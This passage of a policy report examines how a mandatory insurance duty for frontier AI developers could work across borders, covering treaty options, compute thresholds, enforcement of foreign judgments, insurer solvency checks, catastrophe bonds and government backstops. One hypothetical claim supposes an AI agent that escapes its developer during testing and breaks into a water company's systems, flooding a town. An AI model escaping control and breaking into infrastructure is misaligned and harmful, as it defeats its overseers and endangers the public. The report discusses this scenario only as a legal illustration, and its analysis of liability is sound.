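A requirement that applied equally to everyone would cost American developers a great deal. China might accept it more easily if Chinese insurers could qualify under published financial tests that Chinese officials helped apply. The treaty could also accept a Chinese state guarantee as financial security. Each of these concessions would make the treaty depend more on China's willingness to pay foreign victims. American negotiators might doubt that willingness for the same reasons that Chinese negotiators doubt American motives.

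### Three routes to an agreement

A global treaty would leave developers and weak insurers the fewest places to move to. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international agreement on AI in his last address to the General Assembly. The same week, leaders of more than 20 countries and the EU asked for mandatory safety tests and possibly a new global institution (Del Valle, 2026, *UN Chief Calls for AI Pact to Prevent Rise of Killer Robots*). These appeals are about preventing accidents, so negotiators would have to add compensation to an already contentious agenda.

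Governments have struggled to agree even on non-binding statements. In February 2025, 61 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Washington might accept liability more readily than mandatory testing, because the administration already favours liability at home. But Vice President Vance said at the summit that America wouldn't accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and Washington could see letting foreign victims collect billions from those companies in the same way.

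An agreement among the few states that host frontier developers would involve fewer negotiators and cover most of the risk. The US–China dialogue already includes the two most important of these states. A group of democracies might be able to start sooner without China. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, failed to agree on a joint AI declaration in June. But Macron said that several democracies would build a platform for common standards, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*.

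Countries that host AI developers would be negotiating over money that their own companies might owe to foreigners. Suppose two countries host every frontier developer, and each suffers a fifth of the damage from any accident, while the rest of the world suffers the other three-fifths. If the two countries agreed to compensate only their own residents, 60% of the damage would remain uncovered. Compensating everyone would cost their developers two and a half times as much. The hosts would have little reason to agree to that unless other countries offered something in return, such as market access.

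Countries could pass matching laws without a treaty. One legislature could pass a version of the model bill next year, and others could copy it with changes to suit their courts. This route fits Japan's view that countries can supervise AI differently, and is the only one of the three that doesn't have to wait for the United States or China. The EU could go further, because a new liability directive would oblige all its members to adopt similar rules.

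Each legislature would also be free to weaken its copy. One might add an exemption for open models or accept any insurer with a licence, and a developer could then base itself there. Matching laws also wouldn't oblige one country to enforce another's judgments, so a victim in Kenya could win under a law identical to California's and still have to sue again in California.

The national route nevertheless looks the most realistic in December 2026, since no group of governments has opened talks on AI insurance. Countries with similar laws could later make two narrower agreements, one on enforcing each other's judgments and another on which insurers to accept. The second would probably be harder to reach, because each government would have to rely on the others' supervisors to make sure insurers can compensate its citizens.

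## How could the duty be enforced against a developer or insurer abroad?

A country can enforce an insurance duty before an accident by refusing to trade with developers that lack cover. After an accident, its courts can order the developer or insurer to pay. Governments have more power before an accident, because a developer that wants customers, cloud services or chips has a reason to cooperate. Once it owes billions, it may do better to give up the foreign market and ignore the court's order.

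### Finding out who has to insure

Officials need a test they can apply to a company in another country. Most proposals use training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that governments can detect, measure and withhold compute because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain.

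The treaty proposals in the review set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, while the Future of Life Institute's model bill suggests 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 29 days to reach 10²⁶ would reach 10²⁵ in about three days and 10²¹ in 25 seconds. A duty to buy $10 billion of cover couldn't sensibly start at the lowest of these figures. Any threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. One suggestion in the review is to revise it every couple of months, which is far too often if every treaty member has to ratify each change.

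Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but small changes in a test's wording can alter the result a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that such tests can't certify that a system is safe. Nobody can run them until a model exists, and accidents can happen during training and testing. A developer can estimate its compute in advance, so a regulator can ask for insurance before training starts.

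Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and a revenue test would spare small start-ups. But it would miss a well-funded laboratory that hasn't sold anything. The most practical rule is probably to require insurance above a compute threshold, and to let regulators extend the duty to a model below it if tests show that the model is dangerous.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest that developers send their regulator details of the training method, data and hardware before they build a frontier model. The regulator would then check that the training took place on that hardware. It could ask for the insurance policy at the same time, confirm with the insurer that it is genuine, and check that it covers the whole period of training and use.

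### What a country could withhold

The simplest penalty is to ban an uninsured developer's products. Suppose sound cover costs $500 million a year, as in the earlier example, and the developer makes a profit of $60 million a year in each of several similar countries. If one country bans its products, the developer will give up that $60 million rather than insure. If nine ban them together, it would lose $540 million a year, so insuring would be the better choice. The EU or the United States might be a large enough market for its ban to work alone. A ban also takes the product away from local businesses, so a government whose hospitals and banks depend on the model will hesitate to impose one.

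Governments can reach a developer that has no foreign customers through the cloud services it uses. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to report the chips they buy, keep track of customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed firms. If developers needed insurance to hold a licence, an uninsured developer couldn't rent enough computing power to train its next model.

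A developer could get around data centre licensing by building its own data centre in a country that doesn't require licences, or by splitting its training between several operators. Licensing also does little about stolen models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and a thief could use a data centre too small to need a licence.

The United States would matter more than any other member. It has more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026), an article by a London barrister at the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. Without American help, all other countries together could withhold less than a third of that capacity.

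Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines and parts used to make them, could refuse to export them to places that don't enforce the insurance duty. Groups of governments already control exports of missile, nuclear and chemical technology. They share information about sensitive sales and follow a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer turned down by one member can't simply go to another.

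The threat of cutting off chips is strongest against developers that plan to expand, including the richest ones, because chips they already have will keep working. According to Turner, Anthropic has disclosed about $900 billion of future commitments for computing power and infrastructure. A company with such plans would find even a large insurance premium cheaper than losing its supply of chips.

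### Certifying whole countries

Few governments could inspect every foreign developer themselves. Trager and colleagues instead propose an International AI Organization that would inspect countries. It would agree minimum standards with national regulators, and each country would apply them to its own companies. The organisation would certify a country if its laws met the standards and its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports that rely on AI developed in uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

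An insurance duty could be one of the standards. National regulators would still deal with their own developers, which would help keep technical secrets within each country. A country too small to have an expert regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, but would have to punish violations itself.

Aviation already works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. A careful airline may lose its American routes because its government supervises airlines poorly, so it has a strong reason to press that government to improve. A careful AI developer in a country without certification would be in the same position.

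The proposal also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publicly lists weak performers. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues present this as a success but concede that it is hard to know whether money laundering has fallen. A country could likewise pass a sound insurance law but let its officials approve any policy a developer shows them, so inspectors would have to examine the policies themselves.

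The import ban is the hardest part to apply. As proposed, it would cover any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. A car maker might have used a model from such a country to write its brake software, and a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at the car. A ban limited to models and AI services would miss some products but would be much easier to enforce.

Members might also be reluctant to punish an important trading partner. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then continue unless governments acted to stop it. But if one or two large markets left, the remaining members would have to cut off trade with them or abandon the rule. If the United States left, many members would probably abandon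 the rule rather than lose American AI services.

World trade law would probably allow such restrictions. It has exceptions for measures that protect life, health and essential security, as long as they aren't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Lawyers disagree, however, about how far trade law applies to AI. A rule that accepted any insurer meeting published tests would be much easier to defend than one that accepted only insurers from friendly countries.

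### A claim across three countries

Suppose a developer in country B is testing an AI agent when it escapes and breaks into the computers of a water company in country A. It opens a reservoir's gates, floods a town and leaves factories without water. Injuries and physical damage come to $600 million, and the factories lose another $900 million of business. The developer has $300 million, nearly all of it in B, and a $2 billion policy from an insurer in country C, which is nominally more than enough to cover the $1.5 billion in losses.

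Victims must first choose where to sue. A court in the country where the damage happened may accept the case, though the developer will probably object that it did nothing there. Suing in the developer's home country avoids that objection, but judges there may sympathise with an important local employer. Victims of Brazil's Mariana dam disaster sued abroad, in a mass claim in the English courts.

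The court must then decide which country's law applies. Tran notes that it may use the law of the place where the harmful act occurred or where the damage occurred, and that standards of compensation also differ between countries. If country A has strict liability and country B requires proof of carelessness, the choice of law could settle the case.

Even under strict liability, the victims must prove that the developer's agent opened the gates. The water company's records might show only that someone logged in with a stolen password. The best evidence is the developer's record of what the agent did, which is stored in B. A court in A can order the developer to hand it over but can't send anyone to collect it.

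Tran describes proposals to presume that an AI system was defective or dangerous unless the developer proves otherwise. A court could apply a similar presumption to causation if a developer withheld or deleted its records. This would be fairer to developers than a presumption against them in every case, since criminals and other developers' models also break into water companies. Regulators could also require developers, as a condition of their licence, to keep those records and release them to a court after an accident.

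If the developer never appears in court, the judge in A may decide the case without it and award the full $1.5 billion. The developer has almost nothing in A that the court can seize, so the victims have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), from the intergovernmental Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), is the main global treaty on enforcing court judgments abroad. A court in one member country must enforce a qualifying judgment from another without hearing the case again. It may refuse only for listed reasons, such as fraud, failure to notify the defendant in time, or a clear conflict with its own country's public policy.

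An older Hague treaty, from 2005, is of little use after an accident. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025) explains that the 2005 treaty protects English judgments only where the parties had agreed that English courts alone would hear their disputes. The people of a flooded town have no such agreement with the developer. The 2019 convention doesn't require such an agreement, but the judgment still has to meet one of its conditions. The table applies the most relevant conditions to the victims' judgment from A.

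| Condition | Does the judgment from A meet it? |
|---|---|
| The developer was based in the country where the court sits | No, it is based in B |
| It had a branch there, and the claim arose from the branch's activities | No, the test had nothing to do with a branch in A |
| It accepted the court's authority during the case, or argued the case without objecting in time | Only if it chose to cooperate or its lawyers made a mistake |
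| The act that directly caused death, injury or damage to tangible property happened there | Disputed |

The last condition depends on where the harmful act took place, regardless of where the harm occurred. The developer would point out that it built, tested and failed to contain its agent in B. The victims could reply that the harmful act was the agent's break-in, which happened on computers in A. The text leaves unclear which is right. Even if the victims won that argument, they might still be unable to enforce the $900 million for lost business, because the condition covers only claims that arise from injury or damage to tangible property.

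The convention also excludes several kinds of claim that people already bring against AI companies, including defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a bribery scandal couldn't have used it. The convention doesn't cover temporary orders either, such as a freeze on a developer's bank accounts during the case, so the developer could move its money before the judge decides.

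A foreign court may also refuse to enforce damages beyond the victim's actual loss. In the earlier illustration of Robin Hanson's formula, a developer owed $88 million for a $10 million harm. The court could refuse to enforce the other $78 million, which would remove most of the incentive Hanson wanted to create.

Most frontier developers are outside the convention's reach. Its parties are the EU, every EU member except Denmark, and seven other countries: Albania, Andorra, Kosovo, Montenegro, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. Kosovo was the latest to ratify, on 30 November 2026, according to HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026). The membership table in HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2025) shows that the United States signed in 2022 but hasn't ratified, and it doesn't list China. Victims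 trying to enforce a judgment against an American or Chinese developer in its home country would have to rely on that country's own law.

A host country that did join could still try to protect its developers by excluding AI accidents, because the convention lets a member exclude a specific matter in which it has a strong interest. Other members would then not have to enforce that country's own judgments about AI accidents, but a country that hosts many developers and suffers few accidents might accept this.

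An AI treaty would need its own rule requiring members to enforce judgments from the country where the damage occurred. The nuclear conventions require their members to enforce each other's judgments, and the Hague convention excludes nuclear damage. The Hague convention also lets its members apply later treaties on judgments among themselves, so the AI treaty wouldn't conflict with it.

### Arbitration and claims against the insurer

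Companies often send cross-border disputes to arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide the case instead of a court. Courts are generally more willing to enforce a foreign arbitration award than a foreign court's judgment. But arbitration requires both sides to consent, and the people in the flooded town had never dealt with the developer.

A treaty could require every licensed developer and its insurer to agree in advance to arbitrate with anyone who claims that the developer's models harmed them. Victims could then accept that offer after an accident. In many investment treaties, governments similarly agree in advance to face claims from foreign investors. Turner describes how the Chinese owner of a Dutch chip maker is using an investment treaty to seek up to $8 billion from the Netherlands, which had intervened in the company on national security grounds. Foreign investors in an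 AI developer might bring a similar claim against a government that shut the developer down for lack of insurance.

Arbitration suits a few large claimants, such as the water company, better than thousands of injured residents. The arbitrators would need power to hear small claims together and to divide the money if it ran short.

Whichever route they take, the victims need the insurer's money, because the developer has only $300 million and may go bankrupt. If C's law gives them a right of direct action, they can sue the insurer there and seek up to $2 billion. They would have to prove their case again unless C's courts accepted the judgment from A.

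Winning against the insurer in A's courts wouldn't solve this, because the insurer is based in C and the Hague convention has no special provision for direct claims against insurers. An AI treaty could include a right of direct action, as the shipping treaties do. It could also bar policies from insurers that hadn't promised to obey the courts of the country where the damage occurs. Members would still have to agree to enforce those courts' judgments, because the Hague convention recognises consent given during a case but doesn't clearly recognise a general promise made years earlier.

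### Government laboratories and blocked payments

The claim becomes much harder to pursue if the developer is a government laboratory. State immunity would rule out most lawsuits abroad, except over commercial activities, and a separate immunity protects much of a government's property from seizure. If the laboratory sold the agent to companies, the victims might win in A's courts and still be unable to seize B's embassy or its central bank's reserves.

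The Hague convention can cover a judgment even if a government was a party to the case, but it leaves governments' immunities in place and lets a country opt out for judgments involving its own government. It also excludes the activities of armed forces, so people harmed by a military AI model could expect no help from it.

Rules that apply before an accident have the same gap for military and national security AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* deliberately leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across the countries it examined. Military laboratories may have their own rules, but governments often don't publish them, so a foreign regulator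 can't tell whether they exist.

A treaty that asked governments to give up immunity for AI accidents would have to cover both immunity from lawsuits and immunity from seizure of assets, or victims might win judgments they couldn't collect. A government that refused to open its military projects to foreign courts could instead promise a fixed payment for any accident that an independent panel traced to those projects.

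State-owned insurers are easier to sue because selling insurance is a commercial activity. Victims may still have to show that the insurer's money isn't protected as government property. A regulator could avoid this dispute by accepting policies from state-owned insurers only if they have waived, in writing, their immunity from both lawsuits and the seizure of their assets.

Sanctions can also block payment, as they might for Russian tanker insurers. If A has sanctioned the insurer in C, banks in A must freeze or reject its payments. If the payment is in dollars and the United States has sanctioned the insurer, an American bank may block it even though none of the three countries objects. A could also impose sanctions after the accident. If it believed B's government was behind the attack on the reservoir, it might freeze the assets of B's companies and their insurers, including money owed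 to A's own citizens.

Governments can issue licences that allow particular payments despite sanctions, but a victim who needs surgery can't wait years for one. A treaty could require members to exempt compensation for AI accidents from sanctions in advance. Payments would go through a supervised account so that the insurer couldn't use them to evade sanctions. The insurer could also keep some of the compensation money in a neutral country before any accident, though a deposit large enough for a catastrophe would make the policy much more expensive.

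### Why the host country might not enforce the duty

Most of these measures depend on help from B, which licenses the developer, stores the evidence and controls most of the assets. But B gains taxes, jobs and perhaps military advantages from its AI industry, while foreigners may suffer most of the harm. Tran makes the related point that governments may spend too little on preventing damage that builds up slowly across many countries, because they expect others to bear the cost.

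Suppose developers in country B cause $1 billion of expected harm a year, a tenth of it in B. Strict enforcement of the insurance duty would halve the harm but drive some business away, costing B $200 million a year. B's residents would suffer $50 million less harm and foreigners $450 million less. The world would be $300 million better off, but B would be $150 million worse off, so its government would do better to enforce the duty loosely.

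C has even less reason to be strict, because if the insurer fails, the unpaid claims are in A.

State liability could change B's incentives. If a treaty made B pay part of the harm its developers do to foreigners, strict enforcement would save B money as well as lives. In the example, strict enforcement would be worthwhile for B once its share was more than a third. The treaty could reduce that share if B had enforced the rules properly, much as driving carefully protects a driver from liability under negligence law.

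Governments rarely accept open-ended debts to foreigners, though, and a small host country could, like a start-up, be unable to pay the damages. Liability would also give B's officials a reason to deny that the agent came from B, or to help the developer hide its records. A treaty that made governments liable would therefore have to give outside investigators access to the evidence, and the United States and China would be especially likely to resist that.

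Other members of the agreement could stop recognising insurance certificates from a country that approves worthless policies. All of that country's insurers, including the sound ones, would immediately lose their foreign AI business, and they would press their government to supervise the market properly. This threat would work well against a small financial centre that depends on foreign customers, but less well against the United States, because other countries want its models.

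Members could also stop enforcing the offending country's court judgments, but that would mostly hurt people with unrelated claims. The Hague convention isn't designed for this. It lets a member decline to establish treaty relations with a country that joins, as Lexology's *Hague Judgments Convention* (2022) explains, but that option concerns whether relations begin. An AI treaty would need its own rules for suspending a member that stopped enforcing the insurance duty.

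Recognition of a country's certificates could expire every two years unless inspectors renewed it, and lapse automatically if the country left a final judgment in favor of people harmed by AI unenforced for, say, 12 months. The members would then have to vote to keep accepting a lax country's certificates. Suspension shouldn't depend on a vote by governments that fear being suspended next. Europe's insurance supervisors have already struggled to discipline one another.

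## Which safeguards would keep out insurers that cannot pay?

Treaty members can punish a country for approving worthless policies only if they can tell which policies are worthless. Checking paperwork is cheap and would catch forged certificates and bad wording, but checking whether an insurer could pay $50 billion is much harder. For sums that large, victims would be safer with money set aside in advance, or with a claim on other developers or a government.

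### Checks on the insurer and the policy

American nuclear rules are a good model for the paperwork. eCFR's *Title 10*, the online edition of the federal energy regulations, requires a reactor operator to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a copy of its insurance policy. The insurers must certify that the copy is true and that the policy is in force. At least 30 days before the policy ends, the operator must show that it has renewed it or has other financial security. The NRC can also demand proof that the insurers may do business in the United States and have "clear ability" to meet their obligations.

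An AI treaty could combine similar rules with several other checks.

| Check | How it works | What it stops | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rating | An agency must grade the insurer above a set level | Thin capital | Shuts out new insurers without a rating | The agency is too generous or notices trouble too late |
| Shared list of approved insurers | Members accept only insurers on the list | Insurers from lenient countries | Joint reviews, and disputes over who gets on | The list goes out of date or follows the most lenient member |
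| Limit on captives | A developer's own insurer counts only for assets it holds outside the group | Captives that lend their money back to their owners | Ties up the developer's money | The developer finds a friendly outside insurer to front for it |
| Standard policy terms | The law fixes the wording, with few exclusions and a right of direct action | Policies with ways out | Higher premiums, or fewer insurers willing to sell | An insurer with no money can use perfect wording |
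| Public register | The insurer confirms each policy itself and reports changes | Forged and lapsed policies | Small | It proves that a policy exists, and nothing about the insurer's capital |

Florida's weak home insurers chose and paid the agency that rated them. An AI regulator could choose the agency itself and ask it whether the insurer could pay the full limit of a particular policy. The regulator could also adopt a rule from the American states, which cap the risk an insurer can keep on any one policy at a tenth of its capital. An insurer would then need $500 billion of capital to keep all of a $50 billion policy, so insurers would have to share any very large policy, whatever their ratings.

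A shared list would depend on supervisors, who can disagree even within one agency. Some officials at Romania's regulator had called Euroins solvent, which made the decision to withdraw its licence controversial, according to CMS Law-Now. Foreign reinsurance slows such judgments. City Insurance, the Romanian motor insurer that failed in 2021, had reinsured 90% of its contracts in tax havens. The authorities in the Cayman Islands and Barbados took a year to answer questions about it, according to Radio Romania International's *Scandal in the insurance sector*. Members of an AI treaty could set a deadline for replies and give an insurer no credit for a reinsurer whose supervisor missed it.

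With the limit on captives, the captive in the earlier example would count only for the $0.5 billion it has, even if its policy promised $50 billion. A developer could also offer its own wealth as security. The NRC accepts this from reactor operators that file three years of audited accounts, plus newer figures if the latest accounts are more than 90 days old. But regulators can't tell from accounts what an AI developer would be worth the day after a catastrophe.

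If policies used standard wording, officials would only have to read the changes, and LaMia's exclusion of Colombia would have stood out. The federal nuclear rules include a model policy. The Vienna Convention, in the IAEA text cited here, adds two protections that an AI treaty could copy. An insurer must give the public authority at least two months' written notice before it cancels a policy. The insurer also can't dispute the amount, type or duration of cover stated on its own certificate for nuclear material in transit.

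Even a standard policy needs checking after each claim. *Insurance*, by American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that insures American reactors, describes a main policy with a single $500 million limit for the whole life of a site. Earlier claims could leave much less for the victims of a later accident.

In European motor insurance, a driver's international insurance card counts as valid if the responsible national body doesn't answer a query about it within six weeks (Council of Bureaux, *Internal Regulations*, 2025). An AI register could likewise treat a policy as in force until the insurer reported otherwise, so an insurer that failed to report that a policy had ended would still have to pay claims under it.

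### When trade law allows a country to refuse a foreign insurer

Refusing foreign insurers can breach a country's trade commitments. Under the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, each member lists the kinds of insurance it opens to foreign companies. It generally may not treat one member's companies worse than another's.

The treaty's annex on financial services allows "prudential" measures, such as those that protect policyholders or keep the financial system stable, as long as a country doesn't use them to avoid its commitments. Accident victims aren't usually policyholders, but the annex gives policyholders only as an example, so a published test of insurers' finances would probably qualify. A rule that rejected every Chinese insurer regardless of its finances would be much harder to defend as prudential.

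Members may also recognise each other's supervision, but they must give other countries a fair chance to join the arrangement or show that their own supervision is as good. A shared list of approved insurers would need an open application process. Otherwise, a country whose insurers were left off the list could complain that it was protectionist.

### Money set aside before an accident

A trust account avoids most of the uncertainty about an insurer's solvency. The developer or insurer deposits cash or government bonds with an independent trustee, who may release them only to victims or, once the risk has ended, back to the depositor. This protects the money from the depositor's other creditors and stops a captive insurer from lending it back to its parent company. The Vienna Convention similarly reserves nuclear insurance money for compensation and requires members to let it cross borders.

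The main drawback of a trust is the cost of leaving so much money idle. At the 2% a year used in an earlier example, every $1 billion would cost $20 million a year. A trust can also fail if the law lets the owner fund it with the developer's own shares, which would lose value in the accident, or if sanctions freeze the account.

A catastrophe bond sets aside investors' money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue these bonds, which insurers and reinsurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate company, investors buy its bonds, and the company keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors yearly interest. If a defined AI disaster happens, the company releases some or all of the money for compensation, and the investors lose that amount. The company can't be thinly capitalized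 because it holds the full sum from the start.

The interest would be high because nobody knows how likely a disaster is. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so a $1 billion bond would cost 10% to 14% a year, or $100 million to $140 million. The average American nuclear site pays $1.5 million a year for its $500 million policy, or 0.3% of the limit, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

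If five leading developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds could supply $350 million to $500 million, at most 1% of a $50 billion requirement. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds and investors gained confidence. These figures are guesses, since no AI catastrophe bond has a record of losses.

To reward careful developers, the interest would rise or fall with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", a score that independent auditors would give each developer's safety practices. A reliable index would give developers a clear reason to improve, but nobody has built one, and developers might learn to score well without becoming much safer.

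The way the bonds define a disaster could still leave victims unpaid, as an exclusion in an insurance policy can. Making payment depend on a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker, but the bonds might pay nothing if an accident killed people in some other way. The article suggests combining the two, so that the event would move the money into a protected account and a court would then confirm who was liable before anyone was paid.

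Investors also have a reason to dislike AI disasters in particular, because an AI catastrophe would probably cut the value of their technology shares at the same time as they lost money on the bond. A hurricane has little effect on their other investments. Some investors might protect themselves by betting against technology shares. The article argues that if nobody bought the bonds, it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. It could also mean that the bonds were badly designed or that investors already owned too many technology shares.

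### Charges on the whole industry

An industry mutual could hold money that developers pay in before an accident. If ten developers each contributed $400 million, it would have $4 billion. The developers would also have a reason to watch each other, as members of the shipowners' clubs do. Many of the largest American law firms already run mutuals together, even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance.

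A mutual with its own cash is much safer than a captive, but one that relies on collecting money from its members later is only as sound as those members. Established developers could also use a mutual to keep out a newcomer by refusing to cover it, so supervisors would need to review the mutual's premiums and refusals.

The Price-Anderson Act shows how charges after an accident can work. Once a site's $500 million policy runs out, the operators of all large American reactors share the remaining damage, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge on those payments can raise the total available for damages from $15.5 billion to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

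Victims might wait years for that money. To protect operators' finances, the law limits the charges to about $24.7 million per reactor each year, or roughly $2.3 billion a year across all reactors, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. A federal court must also approve a plan for dividing the money before victims can receive more than 15% of it.

Federal rules require each nuclear operator to guarantee its future charges every year with a bond, a letter of credit, government securities in a protected account or another approved form. It may instead show that it could raise the cash within three months. If an operator doesn't pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay on its behalf and gains a legal claim on all its property. An operator that could afford to repay the NRC but refuses can lose its licence. An AI treaty would need equally strict rules, because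 a charge is worth very little if the developer is bankrupt.

No accident has yet required the second layer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and later compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Quick payments matter a great deal to victims, but these came from ordinary insurance, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

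Price-Anderson would also fall short in a disaster the size of Fukushima, where media reports put damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

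Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would apply a similar idea to AI. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, which would give them a reason to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on audits. The law might need to exempt those agreements from competition rules.

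Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures reflect a developer's size more than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would use no less computing power, so it might owe the same share. To reward caution, Friedman's formula would need some measure of safety practices, and developers would argue over that measure.

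To keep developers from taking more risks at their rivals' expense, Friedman would make the developer responsible for the harm pay everything it can first. This would preserve its reasons to be careful, but it could bankrupt a company that was close to an important safety breakthrough, or leave a more reckless owner with its staff and models. Friedman therefore considers earlier help, perhaps as a loan that the developer must repay, which would protect the company better but weaken the penalty.

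The peer pressure would work best among developers that could inspect each other. An American developer might be able to demand an audit of an American rival, but it has little influence over a Chinese one and cannot inspect a military laboratory. It might therefore have to pay for accidents that it could not predict or prevent. Shared liability also depends on courts finding someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

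### Countries that answer for missing insurance

Under Article VII of the Vienna Convention, the country where a nuclear plant stands must make up the difference if the operator's insurance is inadequate, up to the operator's liability cap. That country also decides what insurance to accept, so it loses its own money if it approves an insurer that can't pay. This gives it a better incentive than most inspections could to guard against insurers with too little capital, badly worded policies and forged policies.

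For AI, the country that licenses a developer could take on this duty even when the insurer is abroad. It would then have a strong reason to question a $50 billion policy from an insurer with $0.5 billion. But because the duty ends at the liability cap, the country would also have a reason to keep the cap low, as the original Vienna Convention allows.

A government can also fail to pay. Members of the Vienna Convention can't use state immunity to avoid being sued over a nuclear accident, but they can still use it to stop a court from seizing their property. Other promises of public money are even weaker. According to a table by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), Canada's operators cover C$1 billion, and public funds beyond that are available "only if appropriated by Parliament", so Parliament would have to approve the money after the accident.

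The Green Card system for motor insurance makes insurers in each country stand behind one another. It consists of 46 national bureaux representing about 1,500 insurers, according to MTSBU's *Members of Green Card System*. Suppose a Romanian lorry injures a cyclist in Austria. The claim proceeds as follows:

1. The Austrian bureau, or an agent it has approved, handles the claim under Austrian law and pays the cyclist.
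2. It asks the lorry's Romanian insurer for the money and allows two months for payment.
3. If the insurer doesn't pay, the Austrian bureau calls on Romania's bureau, which must pay within a month.
4. Late payments carry interest at 12% a year.

The cyclist doesn't have to investigate a Romanian insurer or sue in Romania. The guarantee applies even if the card is forged, as long as the vehicle is legally registered in the country whose bureau supposedly authorised the card. Between some countries, it also covers foreign vehicles that have no insurance.

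The failure of four Romanian motor insurers between 2015 and 2023 tested the system severely. Romania's bureau reports that it used its members' money to pay the foreign claims those insurers left behind. This account isn't independent, because it comes from the bureau's then director, who also headed the Council of Bureaux, in XPRIMM's *Interview with Sorin Greceanu, President COB, Director General BAAR*. But XPRIMM's *Insurance sector still struggles with fallout of major bankruptcies* also reports that the bureau received about €47 million from Romania's guarantee fund in 2024.

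People inside Romania had a harder time. Moldovan's *Assessment of Romania's MTPL Market* describes critical delays in compensation and rising motor premiums after City Insurance and Euroins failed. The guarantee moved the cost to sound insurers and their customers but did not stop weak insurers from opening.

Bureaux can also end their agreements with a country's bureau. Those in the EEA and Switzerland gave Russia and Belarus 12 months' notice in June 2022, and the agreements ended on 31 May 2023, according to the Swiss National Bureau of Insurance's *Russia and Belarus* (2023). Russia's bureau had needed guarantees from its government to join, Interfax (2023) reports, but those did not keep it in the system. Claims from accidents before the agreements ended remained payable, which would be an important protection in an AI treaty too.

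An AI version of the motor insurance bureaux would suit claims of a few million dollars better than catastrophes. Motor insurers can share thousands of modest claims, but one $50 billion claim could bankrupt every member of a national bureau. Officials would also need to know where a harmful AI system came from. Cars have number plates, and if a plate is missing or doesn't match, the bureaux treat the car as belonging to the country where the accident happened. If AI bureaux adopted that rule, the victims' country would pay for the harm done by every system that nobody could trace.

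### Government as insurer of last resort

Cristian Trout argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments already insure against disasters without admitting it, because they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help or let an essential industry collapse. He would therefore make developers of the largest models pay the government in advance for this protection, through a fee for each training run based on the computing power used and estimates of the risk.

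The government would get those estimates by surveying independent experts and developers. It would reward answers that were more common than respondents predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Because a developer would gain from understating its own risk, Trout suggests leaving its answers out when calculating its fee. A developer might still exaggerate a rival's risk, so he wants most respondents to be independent. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

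This scheme would deal with weak insurers by removing private insurers from the largest risks. Victims would depend instead on a government, which usually has far more money but may choose not to pay them. Even a willing government couldn't pay for a catastrophe that destroyed its own economy, and Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

Cheap public cover can also be a subsidy. Critics of Price-Anderson say that it spares nuclear companies part of the cost of the worst accidents, while supporters say that it gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be right, because taxpayers have paid little so far but would bear much of the cost of a large disaster. Trout objects that the government used to charge nuclear operators according to their plants' maximum power, so once a plant was built, running it more safely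 did not lower the fee.

### A $50 billion requirement in four layers

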